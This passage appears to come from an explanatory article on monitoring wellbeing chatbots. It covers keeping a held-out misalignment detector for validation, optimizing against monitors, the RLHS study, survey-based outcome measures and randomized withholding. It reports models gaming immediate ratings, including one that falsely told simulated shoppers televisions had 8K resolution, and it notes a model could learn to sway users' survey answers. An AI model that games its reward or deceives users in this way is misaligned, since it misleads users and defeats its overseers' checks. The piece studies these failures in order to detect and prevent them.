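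**A developer could train on one monitor and use a second only to accept or reject the finished model.** MacDermott illustrates the benefit in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* with a test for whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Suppose 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trained every model to pass the test, and passing was easy to fake, the chance could stay at 10%.

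The drawback in this example is that the developer discards 82 of the 100 models. A weaker test also helps much less. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The benefit also shrinks if the developer keeps adjusting one bad model until it passes, because the developer is then optimizing against the checking monitor.

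*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held in reserve. For wellbeing, the reserved measure should rely on different evidence from the one used in training. A second monitor that also checks whether the next message expresses distress would also score reply B higher. Clinicians who read the whole conversation would probably notice that the chatbot had changed the subject. A developer could test a pair of monitors by training a small model against one and measuring whether the other gets worse at finding the remaining problems.

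**Developers could measure outcomes outside the chat.** A survey a day or a week later could show that nobody felt better after reply B. The best evidence for this approach comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models to advise simulated shoppers. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell until it was negative. One model falsely claimed that televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted. When the shoppers learned the simulated outcome of a purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value rose together. This approach also did better than immediate ratings in a study with human participants.

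Simulating how a person will feel next month is harder than simulating whether a television has 8K resolution, so a wellbeing study would need to follow up with real people. In the steering trial, people's first ratings of a warm chatbot also overstated how much they would like it later. But surveys intrude on users' privacy, their results arrive late, and they miss people who don't answer, who may be the worst off.

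Comparing versions by survey also requires many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a version that helps 30% of distressed users and one that helps 27%, a company would need about 3,550 completed surveys per version. If 0.15% of all users were distressed in a given week and one in ten of them responded, each version would need about 24 million weekly users to collect that many surveys in a week. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a small companion app does not.

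Adding survey results to the training reward may not be enough if the monitor still has most of the weight. In the toy case, reply A scores 0.3 on both measures, while B scores 0.7 on the monitor and zero on the survey. A gets the higher reward only if the survey has more than 57% of the weight. Once the survey is part of the reward, the model might also learn to influence users' survey answers, for example by telling them how much better they seem.

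A company could switch the intervention off in randomly chosen conversations and compare them with the rest. Suppose that without the intervention, 10% of users stop voicing distress, and all of those users feel better. Reply B would then raise the success rate measured by the monitor by 60 percentage points. But a survey would show that it lowers the share of users who feel better by 10 points, so doing nothing would be the better choice.

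The company can therefore use random periods to detect gaming only if it also measures outcomes outside the chat. The two measures together also show whether the signal still means the same thing. Here it does not, because everyone who falls silent after reply A feels better and no one who falls silent after reply B does.

If reply A works and the company withholds it from 5% of 10,000 distressed users, about 100 people who would have felt better will not. Withholding it may be acceptable when distress is mild, especially before anyone knows whether the intervention works. Users in clear danger should always get some help, so the company could vary only the form of help they get.
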